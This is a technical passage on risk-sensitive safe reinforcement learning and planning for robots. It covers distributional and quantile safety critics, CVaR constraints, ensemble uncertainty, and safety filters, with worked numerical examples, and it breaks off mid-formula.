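A planner that simulates ten steps misses any cost that arises later. A safety critic can account for later costs by predicting the total future cost of an action. Parthasarathy and colleagues used a critic that predicted the average of this total, but a critic can also learn its whole distribution.

Let Z(s,a) be the random total cost after action a in state s, with later costs multiplied by successive powers of a discount factor γ just below 1. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation

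$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}c(s,a)+\gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the D means that both sides have the same distribution. During training, the observed cost plus the critic's own prediction for the next state serves as the target for the current one. The critic can therefore learn from single recorded steps and doesn't need complete episodes.

Estimating the quantile requires the whole cost distribution because averaging the quantiles of the possible next states can give the wrong answer. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a corridor, where the cost is always 0, or to a staircase, where the cost is 100 with probability 8% and 0 otherwise. The 95% quantiles are 0 for the corridor and 100 for the staircase, which average 50. But the overall chance of a cost of 100 is only 4%, so the correct 95% quantile for the action, ignoring the discount,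 is 0.

*Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic* (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adds such a critic to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy using learned predictions of its future reward. The policy acts without searching over candidate trajectories, but a planner could use the same critic to score the states where its simulations end.

Their critic predicts the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost and assumes a normal distribution, for which

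$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma .$$

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For α = 0.1, the formula adds about 1.75 standard deviations to the mean. The policy maximises reward minus a safety weight times this CVaR. The weight, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the CVaR exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing a hazardous area, with a cost limit of 15.

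| Agent | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Constraint on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Constraint on CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Constraint on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Constraint on CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a constraint on mean cost satisfied it, but almost all of that cost came from the worst tenth of its runs, which averaged 141.8 and so contributed 14.2 to the mean. The agent with the strictest CVaR constraint brought the average cost of its worst tenth under the limit, but it had the lowest return of any trained agent. Small differences in the table are weak evidence because each algorithm had only three training runs.

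A normal distribution fits such lopsided costs badly. If nine runs in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 141.8, the standard deviation is 42.5. Even with the correct mean and variance, the normal formula gives a CVaR of about 89.

A later version by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, drops the normal assumption. It uses an implicit quantile network, which takes a level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the cost quantile at that level. Training draws two random levels, τ and τ′, and computes

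$$\delta=c+\gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a')-Z_\tau(s,a).$$

The check loss at level τ, smoothed at the corner, then penalises this difference. The algorithm estimates CVaR by averaging the network's outputs at random levels between 1−α and 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing may bias the learned distribution.

They compared the two critics in an invented game in which a spy decides how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, which gives the distribution of total cost two peaks. In that variant, the agent with the normal assumption exceeded the limit at α = 0.1, while the agent with the quantile network stayed within it at every α they tried.

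The robot tasks were harder. With α = 0.5, the constraint applied to the average cost of the worst half of runs.

| Task | Cost limit | Normal critic: worst-half cost | Normal critic: return | Quantile critic: worst-half cost | Quantile critic: return | Return with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 8 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Several hazards | 25 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 28.9 |
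| Car pressing buttons among moving obstacles | 25 | 63.0 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 0.6 | 21.4 |

Only the quantile critic kept the cost within the limit on all three tasks, though on the car task it did so by achieving almost nothing.

The assumed shape of the distribution can't be the only reason the normal critic failed. With α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so the assumed shape has no effect. Yet that version still had mean costs of 40.4 and 65.0 on the two harder tasks, against a limit of 25. Yang and colleagues suggest that the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe, so the safety weight settled at a low value and the policy stopped improving.

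### Newer ways to constrain the tail

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, address this failure by taking the critic out of the decision about the weight. Their algorithm keeps an implicit quantile critic to guide the policy, but updates the weight λ from the costs of recent episodes W:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-d)\bigr),$$

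where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the critic is too optimistic, the episodes turn out more costly than predicted and the weight rises anyway. The correction comes only after the agent has incurred those costs, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so with a real robot. It is also noisy, because a window of 100 episodes would contain only ten in the worst tenth.

The algorithm had the lowest cost on seven of ten simulated tasks. One task rewards a four-legged robot for running but limits its speed. On that task, the algorithm had an average cost of 3.6 and a return of 3,104, compared with 10.6 and 2,846 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic.

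CVaR is not the only possible target. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the quantile of the total cost directly. To reduce it, they need to know how it responds to the policy's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta q=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F(q)}{f(q)},$$

where F is the cumulative distribution of the total cost and f its density. They can estimate the numerator from sampled episodes, but the density is difficult to estimate. Since it is always positive, they leave it out and keep only the direction of the change.

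They also "tilt" the updates of the safety weight. Early in training, the cost quantile may be several times the limit, so the weight rises quickly. It comes down slowly, because the quantile can't be negative and so is never below the limit by more than the limit itself. Until the weight comes down, the policy is too cautious. Tilting makes the weight rise more slowly and fall faster when most of the recent quantile estimates are over the limit. On the simplest task at the 95% level, this increased the return from 10.3 to 14.2. The slower rise probably also means more violations early in training.

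With a cost limit of 15, an agent with a constraint on the mean kept its average cost near the limit, but fewer than 70% of its episodes stayed within it. The new method kept 89–90% of episodes within the limit at the 90% level and 93–95% at the 95% level. An earlier method, which approximated the quantile by adding a term to the mean, was slightly safer in most tests but had much lower returns, including 2.1 on the simplest task at the 95% level.

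Gao and colleagues tackle the shortage of tail data by assuming a shape for the tail. According to extreme value theory, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a fatter tail. If a share p of all costs exceeds u, the quantile is

$$Q_{1-\alpha}=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{p}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

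For example, if u = 20, p = 0.2, σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, the 95% quantile is 28 and the 99% quantile is 40.5. Out of 1,000 trajectories, 200 contribute to the fit, although only ten lie above the 99% quantile. However, the estimates depend on the assumed shape. The theory requires a high threshold, but Gao and colleagues use the mean cost as theirs, and they acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs don't stand out from ordinary ones.

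They also prove that their estimate has a lower variance than quantile regression. The proof assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, but the Pareto fit uses only costs above the threshold. With the threshold at the median and a target level of 95%, their formulas suggest that the variance is less than half that of quantile regression. Counting only the samples above the threshold shrinks the reduction to about 5%. They recover some samples by reusing episodes from earlier policies.

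In simulation, the method had the best ratio of return to violation rate on seven of eight tasks, and on one task it met the constraint with as few as ten samples for the fit. Gao and colleagues describe it as a zero-violation method, but their guarantee covers only the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) applies the same kind of tail model to CVaR. In its simulations, which include hedging financial options, methods that relied only on the observed costs could perform quite poorly when tail observations were scarce. Its training procedure is practical only for policies with few parameters, which rules out large neural networks.

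### A constraint on the quantile or on CVaR

A quantile constraint does not account for how far costs exceed the limit, and training can make this problem worse. In the method of Li and colleagues, an episode's cost affects the safety part of the update only by being above or below the current quantile. If that quantile is 15, costs of 16 and 1,600 have the same effect, so the update does not push the policy to make its rare failures milder. A CVaR constraint does, but it combines frequency and severity in one number, so a few disasters and many moderate overshoots can have the same CVaR.

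CVaR is also harder to estimate. It depends on every cost in the tail, so one extreme episode can change it a lot while barely moving the quantile. With α = 0.05, the standard error of a CVaR estimated from samples is about 17% larger than that of the quantile when costs are normally distributed, and 43% larger when they are exponential. If the tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ of 0.5 or more, the CVaR estimate has infinite variance, while the variance of the quantile estimate remains finite.

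Keswani and colleagues prove that a learned critic's error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where δ is the root mean squared error of the predicted quantiles across all levels and α is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. The bound is 3.2δ for the worst tenth of outcomes and 10δ for the worst hundredth. A critic that is accurate over most of the distribution can therefore be badly wrong about its tail.

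CVaR also requires different training from the quantile. The quantile minimizes the expected check loss, but no loss on single outcomes is minimized by CVaR alone. A network therefore has to learn the quantile as well, as in the terrain maps, or average many quantiles, as in the implicit quantile critics.

The choice between the quantile and CVaR depends on whether the cost measures severity. If it only records whether a collision happened, every violation is equally bad and CVaR adds little. If it measures impact force or the number of steps spent in danger, CVaR is worth the extra data. A designer with too few tail samples for a stable CVaR estimate could constrain the quantile and cap the damage by other means, such as a speed limit.

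### Where there are no data

The check loss compares predictions with recorded costs, so it doesn't constrain predictions for situations missing from the data. Those predictions are extrapolations at any quantile level. Fan and colleagues tested this by leaving one limestone cave out of the training data for their terrain maps. The cave had jagged rocks, narrow passages and water channels that the other sites lacked. Predictions for it were clearly worse than those of a network trained on scans from the cave.

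Sparse data can also reduce the predicted spread to zero. Suppose only one recorded trajectory passes through a doorway, and its cost is 12. A prediction of 12 has zero check loss at every quantile level, so a flexible network can output 12 as both the median and the 99% quantile, even though a single trajectory is little evidence of how much the cost varies. Conformal calibration, which corrects predictions using held-out data, can't be relied on to fix this, because it assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

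Yang and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work. Fan and colleagues estimated it without an ensemble by giving their tube network an extra output that stays near zero for familiar inputs and grows for unfamiliar ones. They widened the tube in proportion to this output. On the vehicle with six state variables, this brought the tube's coverage closer to the chosen level, especially when there were few training episodes. However, they set the strength of the widening by hand, and they assume in their safety guarantee that the extra output measures the uncertainty correctly.

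## Estimating the quantile when the model itself is in doubt

A network trained on a single trip through a doorway, with a cost of 12, can predict 12 at every quantile level. Many other networks would fit that trip just as well but predict different costs for the next one. An ensemble, or a distribution over possible models, shows how much these predictions differ. The planner must then combine them into one number to compare with the limit, and how it combines them can determine whether a trajectory passes.

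### From an ensemble to a single score

To build an ensemble of five cost models, an engineer trains five networks from different random initial weights, each on its own version of the data. These versions usually come from bootstrapping, which draws as many records as the log contains, at random and with replacement, so each network trains on about 63% of the distinct records. The chance that all five train on the doorway trip is only about 10%. Networks trained without it have to extrapolate, and their predictions for the doorway will probably differ.

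Some ensembles have less variety. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020), the members differ in their initial weights and in the order of the training batches, but they share the encoder, the part of the network that compresses camera images. If the encoder discards the information about a hazard, no member can detect that hazard.

Each member then predicts the total cost of the candidate trajectory. If the dynamics are also uncertain, each member simulates the whole trajectory with its own dynamics model. Switching members at every step would let their errors cancel. Suppose each member makes the same error at every step, and these errors have a standard deviation of 1 across the ensemble. Over ten steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 10 if each simulation keeps one member, but only 3.2 if it draws a new member at each step.

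Suppose the five predictions are 14, 16, 18, 20 and 27, and the limit is 25. The mean is 19, which is below the limit. The 95% quantile is 27, which is above it, because no smaller value has at least 95% of the predictions at or below it. Every level above 80% gives 27 too, so raising the level from 85% to 99% doesn't change the quantile.

Many engineers use the mean plus k standard deviations instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures disagreement as the average squared distance from the ensemble mean, which is 20 here. Dividing by four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample, gives a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. With k = 1.645, the score is 27.2.

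### What five members can support

If the true cost were one more draw from the same distribution as the five predictions, each of the six values would be equally likely to be the largest. The true cost would then exceed all five predictions with probability 1/6, so their maximum corresponds to a level of about 83%. With M members the probability is 1/(M+1), so a 95% level needs at least 19 members and a 99% level needs at least 99.

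The mean plus k standard deviations can exceed the largest prediction, but it relies on an assumed shape for the distribution. Even if that shape is exactly normal, with five members k = 1.645 gives a level of about 90% rather than 95%, because the mean and standard deviation are rough estimates. Reaching 95% requires k = 2.34, which raises the score from 27.2 to 30.7.

Members trained on the same log can share its errors, so the true cost usually doesn't behave like one more draw from the same distribution as their predictions. Bootstrapping reproduces the errors that come from which log happened to be collected, but not the errors that every log collected in the same way would produce, such as those caused by having no data on icy floors. If all five members underestimate the cost by an extra 10 points, the spread among their predictions doesn't change. With a standard deviation of 5, though,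 the true cost then exceeds the largest prediction about three times in four.

The 1/6 figure also applies only to a trajectory chosen in advance, not to one that a planner has picked from hundreds of candidates. The ensemble can overstate uncertainty too, since badly trained members can disagree about situations that the data cover well.

### Gaussian processes and Bayesian world models

A Gaussian process computes a spread directly, without training several models. The engineer specifies how strongly the costs of two situations should be correlated, typically more strongly the more alike the situations are. Each recorded cost then reduces the uncertainty about similar situations. Suppose that before seeing any data, the expected cost of a trip has a standard deviation of 10, and that outcome noise has a standard deviation of 3. After one recorded trip, the uncertainty about the expected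 cost of a new trip is

$$s(\rho)=\sqrt{100-\frac{(100\rho)^2}{100+9}},$$

where ρ is the assumed correlation between the two expected costs. For another trip through the same doorway (ρ = 1), it falls to 2.9. For a somewhat similar doorway (ρ = 0.5) it is 8.8, and for an unrelated place it stays at 10. Adding the noise gives the cost of the next trip through the original doorway a standard deviation of 4.2, not zero.

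These numbers depend on the assumed correlations. Once those are fixed, the spread depends only on where the data lie, not on the recorded costs, so a trip with an unexpectedly high cost does not widen it. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) point out in *EVORA* that earlier Gaussian-process methods for off-road robots assumed equal noise everywhere, and that versions with varying noise need approximations.

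A Bayesian world model has a probability distribution over its weights, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) approximates this distribution by fitting a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training. Each draw is a complete world model, and the method needs less memory and computation than an ensemble. An engineer could draw 19 or 99 models without further training, but their weights would all be close to those from one training run, so the models could share its mistakes.

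### Combining model uncertainty with outcome noise

So far each member has predicted a single number, but a member trained with a distributional loss also predicts outcome noise. Suppose the five members predict normally distributed costs with means of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 27, each with a standard deviation of 3. Each member's 95% quantile lies 4.9 above its mean, so the five quantiles are 18.9, 20.9, 22.9, 24.9 and 31.9. A planner can combine them in several ways.

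| Rule at the 95% level | Score | Verdict with a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the members' quantiles | 23.9 | Accept |
| Pool the distributions, then take the quantile | 29.0 | Reject |
| Take the highest of the members' quantiles | 31.9 | Reject |

Averaging the quantiles removes the model uncertainty, because five members that all predicted a mean of 19 would get the same score of 23.9. If the member with a mean of 27 is right, the trajectory exceeds the limit about 75% of the time, yet a planner using the average accepts it.

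Pooling treats each member as equally likely to be right. The score q solves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}F_i(q)=0.95,$$

where $F_i(q)$ is the probability that member i assigns to a cost of at most q. The pooled probability of exceeding 25 is 16%, almost all of it due to the member with the highest mean. This rule comes closest to an ordinary quantile for someone who has no reason to trust one member over another. However, a lone dissenter loses influence as the ensemble grows. With 20 or more members, one that predicts a certain collision can no longer push the pooled 95% quantile up to the cost of that collision.

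Taking the highest of the members' quantile estimates means that the trajectory must pass the safety check under every member. This helps when only one member predicts a high cost, but the resulting level has no fixed meaning, because adding members can only raise the score. If the member means are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, going from five members to 20 raises the expected maximum by about 3.5 points.

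A planner can approximate pooling by simulating 20 noisy trajectories with each of the five members and sorting the 100 costs. This estimates the noise better, but it still samples the uncertainty about the model with only five members.

Storing the two uncertainties separately also helps. The total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the member means, or 9 + 20 = 29 in this example. More data should shrink the variance of the means but not the noise variance. A normal distribution with that total variance has a 95% quantile of 27.9, slightly below the pooled 29.0, because the pooled distribution has a longer upper tail.

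### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

LAMBDA, the algorithm that As and colleagues built on their Bayesian world model, takes the worst case over models but the average over outcomes. It samples several world models and simulates the current policy in each. For every model it uses critics to estimate the future reward and the future safety cost. It then keeps the largest reward estimate and the largest cost estimate, even if they come from different models:

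$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\,J(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta'}\,J_c(\pi,\theta')\le d .$$

Here θ and θ′ are plausible models, J is the expected reward and $J_c$ is the expected safety cost. Optimism about reward leads the agent to try promising behaviour, and pessimism about cost is meant to keep it from relying on a model that underestimates the cost. If the plausible models gave expected costs of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 27, LAMBDA would compare the highest, 27, with the safety limit. It would not add the 4.9 points for outcome noise, because it limits only the average cost under each model.

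As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the six tasks of Safety Gym's SG6 benchmark. A robot sees only low-resolution images from its own viewpoint and has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. The average cost could not exceed 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. LAMBDA was the only agent to stay within this limit on all six tasks, and it did so after one or two million steps of experience. The algorithms it was compared with learned without a world model and trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million for a four-legged robot.

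On the box-pushing task, LAMBDA never learned to push the box to the goal, which the researchers attribute to how little of the scene the robot could see. Its average cost during training was similar to that of the other algorithms, so the benefit was a safe policy at the end of training rather than safety during it.

When the researchers averaged over five sampled models instead of taking the largest estimates, the policies were less safe and earned less reward. This supports using the spread between models. But averaging removed the optimism and the pessimism together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pessimistic cost estimate contributed.

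### The largest of four cost critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum of several cost predictions to assess single actions. The agent has a fixed policy that adapts to a new task by taking its history of earlier episodes as input. Before each action, the policy proposes candidates, and four critics predict the future cost of each. A "shield" subtracts the largest prediction from the remaining budget, which is the cost limit minus the cost already incurred in the episode. If the result is negative, the shield makes the action less likely. An action predicted to exceed the remaining budget by 2 units keeps 14% of its original weight.

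Taking the maximum of the critics' estimates is meant to prevent one critic's underestimate from making a dangerous action look safe. Kwon and colleagues varied the number of critics in a grid world where the agent can't see the goal or the obstacles.

| Cost critics | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Two | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| One | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| No shield | 0.63 | 1.66 |

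Using four critics gave the best result, but using two led to a higher cost than using one. One or two critics already gave most of the gain in return over the unshielded policy, so the maximum explains only part of the improvement.

The researchers also compared the maximum of the same four critics' predictions with their mean. They counted how often the predicted cost of an action was at least its immediate cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state, as it should be if the critic doesn't underestimate. Taking the maximum raised this share by 1 to 11 percentage points in three of five environments and lowered it by 2 to 3 points in the other two. The maximum can fail to help because it also raises the prediction for the next state. This check only measures whether a critic's predictions are consistent with each other, so they could all be too low and still pass.

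In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell from 253 to 154. In about a fifth of the decisions with budget left, no candidate passed, and sampling 16 candidates instead of one made almost no difference. Kwon and colleagues suggest that large errors in the learned dynamics made the shield too cautious in this task. They prove a bound on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, but the bound includes the critic's error and the prediction error. It does not guarantee that the shielded agent stays within its budget.

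### Separate rules for noisy and unfamiliar terrain

LAMBDA and the Q-barrier shield both reduce uncertainty to a single pessimistic cost. EVORA, a navigation system for off-road robots, uses a different rule for each kind of uncertainty. It learns to predict traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Because two bushes can produce the same sensor readings even though one stops the robot and the other gives way, the network predicts a probability for each of a set of traction values. A separate density estimator measures how common similar terrain was in the training data.

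The density also controls how much the system relies on the network. The final prediction is

$$p=\frac{n_0\,p_0+n\,\hat p}{n_0+n},$$

where $\hat p$ is the network's predicted distribution, $p_0$ is a uniform distribution, $n_0$ is the number of traction values, and n is an amount of evidence proportional to the density. With 20 traction values and n = 180, the uniform distribution has a weight of 10%. On completely unfamiliar terrain, n is close to zero and the prediction is almost uniform.

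To account for outcome noise, the planner simulates each candidate trajectory with the average of the worst α share of traction values. Suppose traction in vegetation is 0.8 half of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The mean is 0.5, a value that never occurs, but with α = 0.4 the planner uses 0.2. It may still cross the vegetation if the detour would take longer. To account for model uncertainty, the planner penalizes any trajectory across terrain whose density falls below a threshold, because the predicted traction there is unreliable.

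In simulated fields of vegetation, planning with the worst 40% of traction values was more successful than planning with the average. It also matched or beat a planner that computed the CVaR of the time to the goal from 1,024 sampled traction maps. It could replan over 50 times a second, compared with 15 for that planner. With a much smaller α, the simulated robot barely moved, and the planner got stuck. In the densest vegetation, a high penalty on all vegetation had the best success rate, although it was slower. Cai and colleagues report that avoiding unfamiliar terrain reduced the number of human interventions in tests with real robots.

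EVORA minimises travel time, and its shortcut relies on low traction making travel time worse. Low traction may not make a safety cost worse. If it makes the simulated robot stop short of an obstacle that a robot with good grip would hit, the collision won't appear in the simulation. A planner that limits collisions would have to compute the tail of the cost distribution directly.

### Agreement while the simulation goes wrong

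All these methods depend on uncertainty being high where predictions are bad. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail in world models that learn from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state without producing an image. The researchers studied the recurrent state-space model used by Dreamer, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms that train policies in imagined trajectories.

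They trained the model five times on each of four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a figure walk. Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict its next latent state. They had each model predict 50 steps ahead, starting from states where the ensemble's predictions agreed closely or from states where they differed most. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

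When predictions started from familiar states, ensemble disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same level, even though the imagined trajectory had moved away from the real one. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training. The ensemble members make similar predictions from those states, so disagreement is low even though the robot is in a different state.

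A cost quantile could be dangerously low if the model predicts the wrong states. Suppose a robot is about to tip over, but the model predicts that it will be walking normally a few steps later because most of the training data show normal walking. Five cost models that evaluate the predicted steps might give totals of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The maximum would be low, and so would the pooled quantile at any level.

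The study measured rewards but not safety costs. The model consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the familiar states were also those where a trained policy performs well. A comparison ensemble that worked on physical quantities such as joint angles behaved as engineers hope. In unfamiliar situations, its imagined trajectories became unstable and the disagreement among its members rose.

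The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The growing gap between disagreement and error is better supported, with 500 imagined trajectories for each setting. The ensemble was five small predictors attached to one world model, so five separately trained world models might disagree more. Berger and colleagues expect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, and that the latent model may have to change.

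### Treating high uncertainty as unsafe

Another approach rejects a trajectory for being unfamiliar, whatever its predicted cost. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this approach in a safety filter, a program that checks each action of another controller and replaces it with a fallback if it could lead to failure. The filter, called UNISafe, learns which actions are safe from trajectories generated by a world model. Without the test for unfamiliarity, these trajectories can be badly wrong. In one example, a simulated car entered an obstacle that was missing from the training data, then jumped to a safe position in the next frame.

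Seo and colleagues let an ensemble predict the next latent state as a distribution, and measure the disagreement u as

$$u=H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of member k, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the members' own entropy removes most of the outcome noise. With the version of entropy that the researchers use, the five cost distributions from the earlier example have a disagreement of 0.55. If each had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, it would be only 0.09, because the differences between their means would be small compared with the noise.

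The filter counts a state as a failure if the safety classifier ℓ labels it unsafe or if u exceeds a threshold ε. It combines the two conditions in one margin,

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where z is the latent state and κ a positive scale factor, and a negative value means failure. The threshold comes from held-out familiar data and limits how often the filter raises false alarms. It guarantees nothing about how many real hazards the filter catches.

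In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
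| Known failures and high variance of member means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the uncertainty test reduced failures by a third and slightly increased successes. The variance of the member means does not account for noise, and using it instead of u left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. With u, one attempt in five still failed.

Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on the assumption they question. UNISafe is partly protected because it checks every imagined transition and keeps the worst result. A short burst of disagreement at the start is enough to flag a trajectory, even if it later drifts back to familiar states. A planner with a cost quantile could do the same by rejecting any candidate whose disagreement exceeds ε at any step, rather than averaging disagreement over the trajectory. But neither method would detect errors that build up from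 a familiar start while disagreement stays low.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows a more basic failure. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery region in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score did not change noticeably when the car entered the region, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Every member of the ensemble had learned the old speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

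In a simulated robot-arm task, the same filter was too cautious. When Cao and Bansal changed the time step or delayed the camera images, it had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and left the arm stalled.

Their alternative compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The filter then assumes the worst state within some distance of its prediction, and that distance grows with recent errors. In the slippery region the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. On a real robot arm that held a tomato in a dustpan and worked from delayed images, this filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any of the others. However, it can react only after a prediction has been wrong, so it offers little protection when the first error is already a collision.

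## Applying the quantile to whole trajectories inside a planner

The cost limit applies to a trajectory's total cost, but the learned models predict one step at a time, so the planner has to add up uncertain costs. It can take the quantile before or after adding them, and the order affects which trajectories pass.

### Adding before taking the quantile

Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, and the cost of each is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The 95% quantile of one step is 3.645, and ten of these add up to 36.4. The quantile of the total depends on how the costs of different steps vary together. If every pair of steps has correlation ρ, it is

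$$Q_{0.95}(C)=20+1.645\sqrt{10+90\rho}.$$

| Costs at different steps | Standard deviation of the total | 95% quantile of the total | Verdict with a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.2 | 25.2 | Accept |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | Reject |
| Move together | 10 | 36.4 | Reject |

A planner that adds the per-step quantiles gets 36.4 in every case. It would reject the trajectory even if the costs were independent, in which case the total exceeds 30 on fewer than one trip in a thousand.

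Adding per-step quantiles can also underestimate the risk. Suppose each of ten steps has a 4% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs 0. The 95% quantile of each step is 0, so the quantiles add up to 0. But if the steps are independent, at least one of them costs 100 on about a third of trips, and the 95% quantile of the total is 200. Adding per-step CVaRs never underestimates the CVaR of the total, but it can greatly overestimate it. In this example, the worst-5% CVaRs add up to 800, while the CVaR of the total is 213.

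### Safety per step and safety per trajectory

The same problem arises when the safety cost only records whether a violation happened. If each of eight steps is safe with probability 95%, the whole trajectory could be safe with a probability of only 60%. This is the worst case, in which no two violations ever fall on the same trajectory. With independent steps the figure is 66%, and if violations always occur together it is 95%. Statisticians call the worst case the union bound:

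$$P(\text{any violation})\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}P(\text{violation at step } t).$$

To guarantee that the whole trajectory is safe with 95% probability without knowing the correlation between steps, a designer can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the eight steps. Each step then has to be safe with a probability of about 99.4%.

The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each time step separately. A 5% limit per step would guarantee only a 60% chance of avoiding a collision over eight steps. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability of any violation along the whole trajectory.

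Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, point out that under such constraints a controller may allow as many unsafe trajectories as the limit permits, because this can lower its average running cost. Controllers usually minimise that average over all trajectories, safe and unsafe, and an unsafe trajectory can have a low running cost. A crashed quadcopter, for example, stops using its battery. They propose averaging the running cost over safe trajectories only.

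A planner with a quantile test can have the same problem when it ranks the candidates that pass. Suppose a candidate earns a reward of 10 in nine simulations and 60 in a tenth, where it cuts through a forbidden area. Its average reward is 15, so the planner ranks it above a safe candidate that always earns 12. If the planner leaves out the simulation that exceeds the cost limit, the average falls to 10 and the safe candidate ranks higher.

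Even a joint constraint covers only one plan. If a robot follows 100 plans to the end during a trip, each plan must have a 99.95% probability of being safe for the union bound to guarantee 95% for the whole trip. A robot that replans at every step will often do better than the bound suggests, because it can abandon a plan that is going wrong, but the test on each plan doesn't establish how much better.

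### One model for the whole simulation

To estimate the distribution of the total safety cost, the planner simulates each candidate many times. *HopCast* (2025) describes a common procedure, trajectory sampling, in which every ensemble member simulates several copies of the robot, called particles. At each step, the member predicts a normal distribution for the particle's next state and draws the state from it. Each particle stays with the same member for the whole trajectory. The planner adds up the safety cost of each simulated trajectory and takes the quantile of the totals.

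Switching ensemble members between steps would let their lasting errors cancel. In the ten-step example, suppose half the variance of each step's cost comes from a model error that lasts the whole trajectory, and half from noise that is independent at each step. The correlation between steps is then 0.5, and the correct quantile of the total cost is 32.2. A planner that drew a new member at every step would treat the lasting error as independent noise and get 25.2. With a limit of 30, it would accept the trajectory, even though the total cost has a 9% chance of exceeding the limit.

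The simulations take a lot of computation. Evaluating 500 candidates with 100 ten-step simulations each requires 500,000 predictions, so a search with eight rounds needs four million before the robot takes one action.

### Compounding the risk at every step

Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, a navigation system for off-road robots, use neither the CVaR of the total nor a plain sum. They work backwards from the end of the path:

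$$J=R_0+\rho\bigl(R_1+\rho(R_2+\dots+\rho(R_N))\bigr),$$

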